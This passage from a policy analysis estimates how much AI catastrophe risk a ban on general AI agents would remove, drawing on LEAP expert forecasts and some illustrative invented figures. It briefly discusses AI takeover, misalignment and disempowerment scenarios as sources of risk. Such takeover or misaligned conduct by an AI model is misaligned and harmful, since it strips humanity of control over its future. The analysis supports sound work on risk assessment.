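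Trust in institutions also affects the result through *k*. A person who thinks governments are too slow and divided to control AI will tend to have a high total and, for the same reasons, to expect a ban to be evaded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her total is 40 per cent, her covered share 90 per cent and her *k* only 0.3. She would then expect the rule to remove about 11 percentage points of risk. A man with more faith in governments might have a total of 5 per cent, a covered share of 60 per cent and a *k* of 0.9, so he would expect it to remove about 2.7 points. Her total is eight times his, but she expects the rule to remove only four times as much risk.

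## Checking the result against forecasts for slow and fast AI progress

The covered shares so far rest on source shares and dependence factors, all of which people can reasonably dispute. Another method avoids both by comparing forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in two worlds, one where AI stays a capable assistant and one where it matches the best humans. The difference is roughly the risk that depends on general agents, and nobody has to decide whether a particular disaster would be misuse or misalignment.

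The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of this kind in the ninth wave of LEAP, its expert panel. In that survey, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report. The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the slow figure to the rapid one.

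| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 92% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 19% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 30% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 34% |

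Taken at face value, the answers for 2100 mean that about four fifths of the risk disappears if AI stays an assistant.

The panel also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 per cent. If the 2 per cent risk from AI under slow progress is 30 per cent of the total, the total is about 6.7 per cent. That leaves 4.7 points for other causes, compared with 5 under rapid progress. Slow progress would then remove about eight of the 15 points, a little over half of the total risk. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

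Some of the gap may come from how panellists labelled catastrophes. Those who attributed a large part of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. A panellist with this view might call a nuclear war "AI-related" in the rapid world but not in the slow one, even if it was equally likely in both.

### Cybercrime and democratic backsliding

Cybercrime falls much less than catastrophe does. The panellists expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to drive future losses, and criminals can do all of that without a general agent.

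The 34 per cent reduction for 2031 also understates how much AI-enabled crime needs general agents, because much cybercrime doesn't involve AI. Losses were already nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they would have stayed at that level without AI, then AI adds $49 billion in the rapid world and $25 billion in the slow one, a reduction of 49 per cent. If they would have grown to $35 billion without AI (an invented figure), the reduction is 69 per cent. All three results fall within the range of 0.2 to 0.7 used earlier for misuse, although fraud is weak evidence about pandemics or coups.

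We can't calculate a risk reduction from the forecasts of democratic backsliding. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave chances of roughly 25 per cent that it would reach four or more and 5 per cent that it would reach five or more. The first forecast is a central estimate of the number and the others are probabilities of high numbers, so we can't subtract one from the other. The median expert might also have given a substantial chance of four or more without assuming rapid progress.

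### How the slow world differs from a ban

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the long scenario descriptions from the panel's first wave in 2025. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI does well-defined tasks of up to an hour as well as a competent human assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In the rapid scenario, autonomous AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months. A single agent can write a prize-worthy novel, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts, while other agents run the publisher and the studio.

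The rapid-progress world has general agents. The slow-progress world's assistant is also general, but it is worse than skilled people at most kinds of work, so the baseline rule would permit it. A rule as broad as Sanders and Casar's might forbid that assistant. If so, the rule would cover more risk than the comparison implies.

The slow world is a poor guide to how strong narrow systems would be under a narrow-only rule. In that world they are mediocre, with no car able to drive itself everywhere and factory robots limited to repetitive tasks. The rule would let developers make narrow systems as strong as they liked, and money that now goes into general models would probably move into drones and biological design tools. The remaining risk would therefore be higher than 2 per cent, so the rule would remove less than 80 per cent of the total.

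The same difference affects the benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports the tenth wave, the median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. The forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. A narrow-only regime would keep tools like AlphaFold, so it would probably lose less of these benefits than the slow scenario does.

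Timing has the opposite effect, because "slow" describes progress only up to 2030 and general agents could still arrive in the 2040s. Part of the slow world's 2 per cent risk therefore probably comes from general agents that arrive late, and a permanent ban would remove that part. This may partly explain why the reduction is 92 per cent for 2030 but only 80 per cent for the later dates. If half of the 2 points came from late arrivals (an invented share), a permanent ban would leave 1 point and remove 90 per cent of the rapid world's risk.

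The 10 per cent estimate for the rapid world may also be too low as a baseline, because it already allows for regulation. The scenarios in the first wave describe what AI can do, and Murphy and colleagues told forecasters that regulation might stop people from using all of those abilities. Some panellists in the ninth wave expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

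In the slow-progress scenario, nobody knows how to build a general agent by 2030, whereas under a real ban developers might know how and could try to build one in secret. The comparison therefore assumes nearly perfect compliance (*k* = 1), as the covered shares do.

### A conditional forecast is not the effect of a policy

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to illustrate the problem. Forecasters in 2025 might say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. They may be right even if the Democrats do the economy no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president could win the Democrats the election.

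A forecaster asked to assume slow AI progress will wonder what caused it. A war may have cut off the supply of advanced chips, or current methods may have stopped working. If she assumes rapid progress, she may infer that companies raced and governments didn't intervene, and raise her estimate of catastrophe risk for that reason as well. Part of the gap between her two estimates then comes from these background conditions, which a ban on general agents might not change.

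One remedy is to ask forecasters for a probability under each combination of background conditions. The effect of AI progress would then be the difference in probability when only the speed of progress changes. But ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel.

The comparison also assumes that progress would be rapid without a ban, although it might be slow or moderate. In the first wave, the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to say at the end of 2030 that "rapid" was the best description and 28 per cent to say "slow", which leaves 49 per cent for "moderate". If these are the chances of each world, and the risk by 2100 in the moderate world is between 2 and 10 per cent, the overall risk without a ban is between 3.8 and 7.8 per cent. A ban that reduced it to 2 per cent would then remove 48 to 74 per cent of the risk instead of 80.

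Those weights are shaky. The institute at first reported the 23 per cent as the probability of rapid progress, but the question had asked for a share of votes, as a forum user called titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* gives the example of a volcano. Someone who thinks an eruption by 2050 is 51 per cent likely should predict that 100 per cent of volcanologists in 2050 will say it has erupted, since an eruption is more likely than not and they would all know about it. The institute has since corrected its wording.

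The same post objects that even the slow scenario describes AI close to general AI. One of the Murphy paper's co-authors replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If they are right, that scenario now implies almost no further progress and deserves little weight. Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Giving the rapid scenario more weight would bring the reduction closer to 80 per cent.

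### Medians and the threshold

The 80 per cent is a ratio of medians, and the median forecaster's own reduction could be quite different. Three invented forecasters have the same medians as the panel:

| Forecaster | Slow | Rapid | Own reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Second | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| Third | 8% | 16% | 50% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% |

Dividing the medians gives a reduction of 80 per cent, but two of the three forecasters expect only 50 per cent. For AI's share of all catastrophic risk, the institute avoided this problem by calculating each respondent's ratio before taking the median. It could do the same for slow and rapid progress without a new survey.

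The threshold leaves out catastrophes that most people survive, such as a takeover in which AI systems keep humans alive, a permanent dictatorship or gradual disempowerment. Christiano thought that half of AI takeovers would kill most people. Counting the other half would probably raise the rule's estimated reduction in risk, because a takeover needs general agents, but including dictatorships that rely on narrow surveillance tools would lower it.

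### Comparison with the sum by sources

For a fair comparison, the sum by sources should also leave out coups that kill few people. Replacing the misuse factor with the one for biological attacks (0.1 to 0.4) changes the covered shares to 88–94 per cent for the takeover-centred profile, 60–81 for the mixed one and 32–66 for the misuse- and power-centred one. These figures are still approximate, because the source shares would also change if only mass death counted.

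The panel's 80 per cent is at the top of the mixed range. The weighted figure of 48 to 74 per cent overlaps both the mixed range and the misuse-centred one. So under both methods, someone with middling views would attribute at least about half of the risk of mass death from AI to general agents. The results are too far apart to distinguish the mixed profile from either of its neighbours.

We can also work backwards from the covered share to misalignment's share of the total risk. If the covered share is 80 per cent and the risk from other sources has an average factor of *d*, misalignment's share is (0.8 − *d*) / (1 − *d*), which is 75 per cent if *d* is 0.2 and 50 per cent if *d* is 0.6. If the covered share were only 60 per cent, the same values of *d* would give 50 per cent and zero. The reduction could be off by 20 points, so we can't infer from the LEAP answers how much of the risk the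 panel attributes to misalignment.

The LEAP panel may not be typical either. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe of about this size by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. That is higher than the LEAP experts' estimate even with rapid progress. People who worry more may also see a different split between the slow and fast scenarios.

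### The question that would settle it

Earlier projects have asked forecasters and experts about policies directly. Soon after the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop where its professional forecasters and subject specialists evaluated policies for reducing AI risk. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came closer to what we need, because the same experts gave probabilities with and without new mitigations. But each expert had to imagine the mitigations, whereas a question about a narrow-only rule would have to specify the rule.

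One way to stop forecasters from reading anything else into the rule is to let chance decide whether it exists. A panel could consider this case:

*On 1 January 2028 a lottery decides whether a worldwide rule takes effect. The rule forbids anyone to build or run an AI system that acts on its own across most kinds of task at or above skilled human level. It permits every other AI system, and it lasts until 2100.*

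Because the draw is random, forecasters can't infer anything about chip supplies, wars or the competence of governments from the fact that the rule exists. Each forecaster would then give her own probability of catastrophe, rather than guess how others will vote, in three cases: no rule, a rule that everyone obeys, and a rule with as much evasion as she expects. If her answers were 10, 3 and 6 per cent (invented numbers), the rule would cover 70 per cent of the risk, and *k* would be 4/7, or about 0.57.

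Each forecaster would answer for two outcomes, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years and a permanent loss of control over humanity's future that most people survive. She would also divide each probability among the four sources and an unsorted remainder, so that every catastrophe counts once. Her answers would then give source shares, dependence factors and the total reduction, and would show any inconsistency between them. The organisers should publish the individual answers, because medians alone would bring back the problem of the three forecasters.

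Nobody could score the answers in the usual way, because only one of the worlds will happen. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute is working on a partial substitute by testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the effect.
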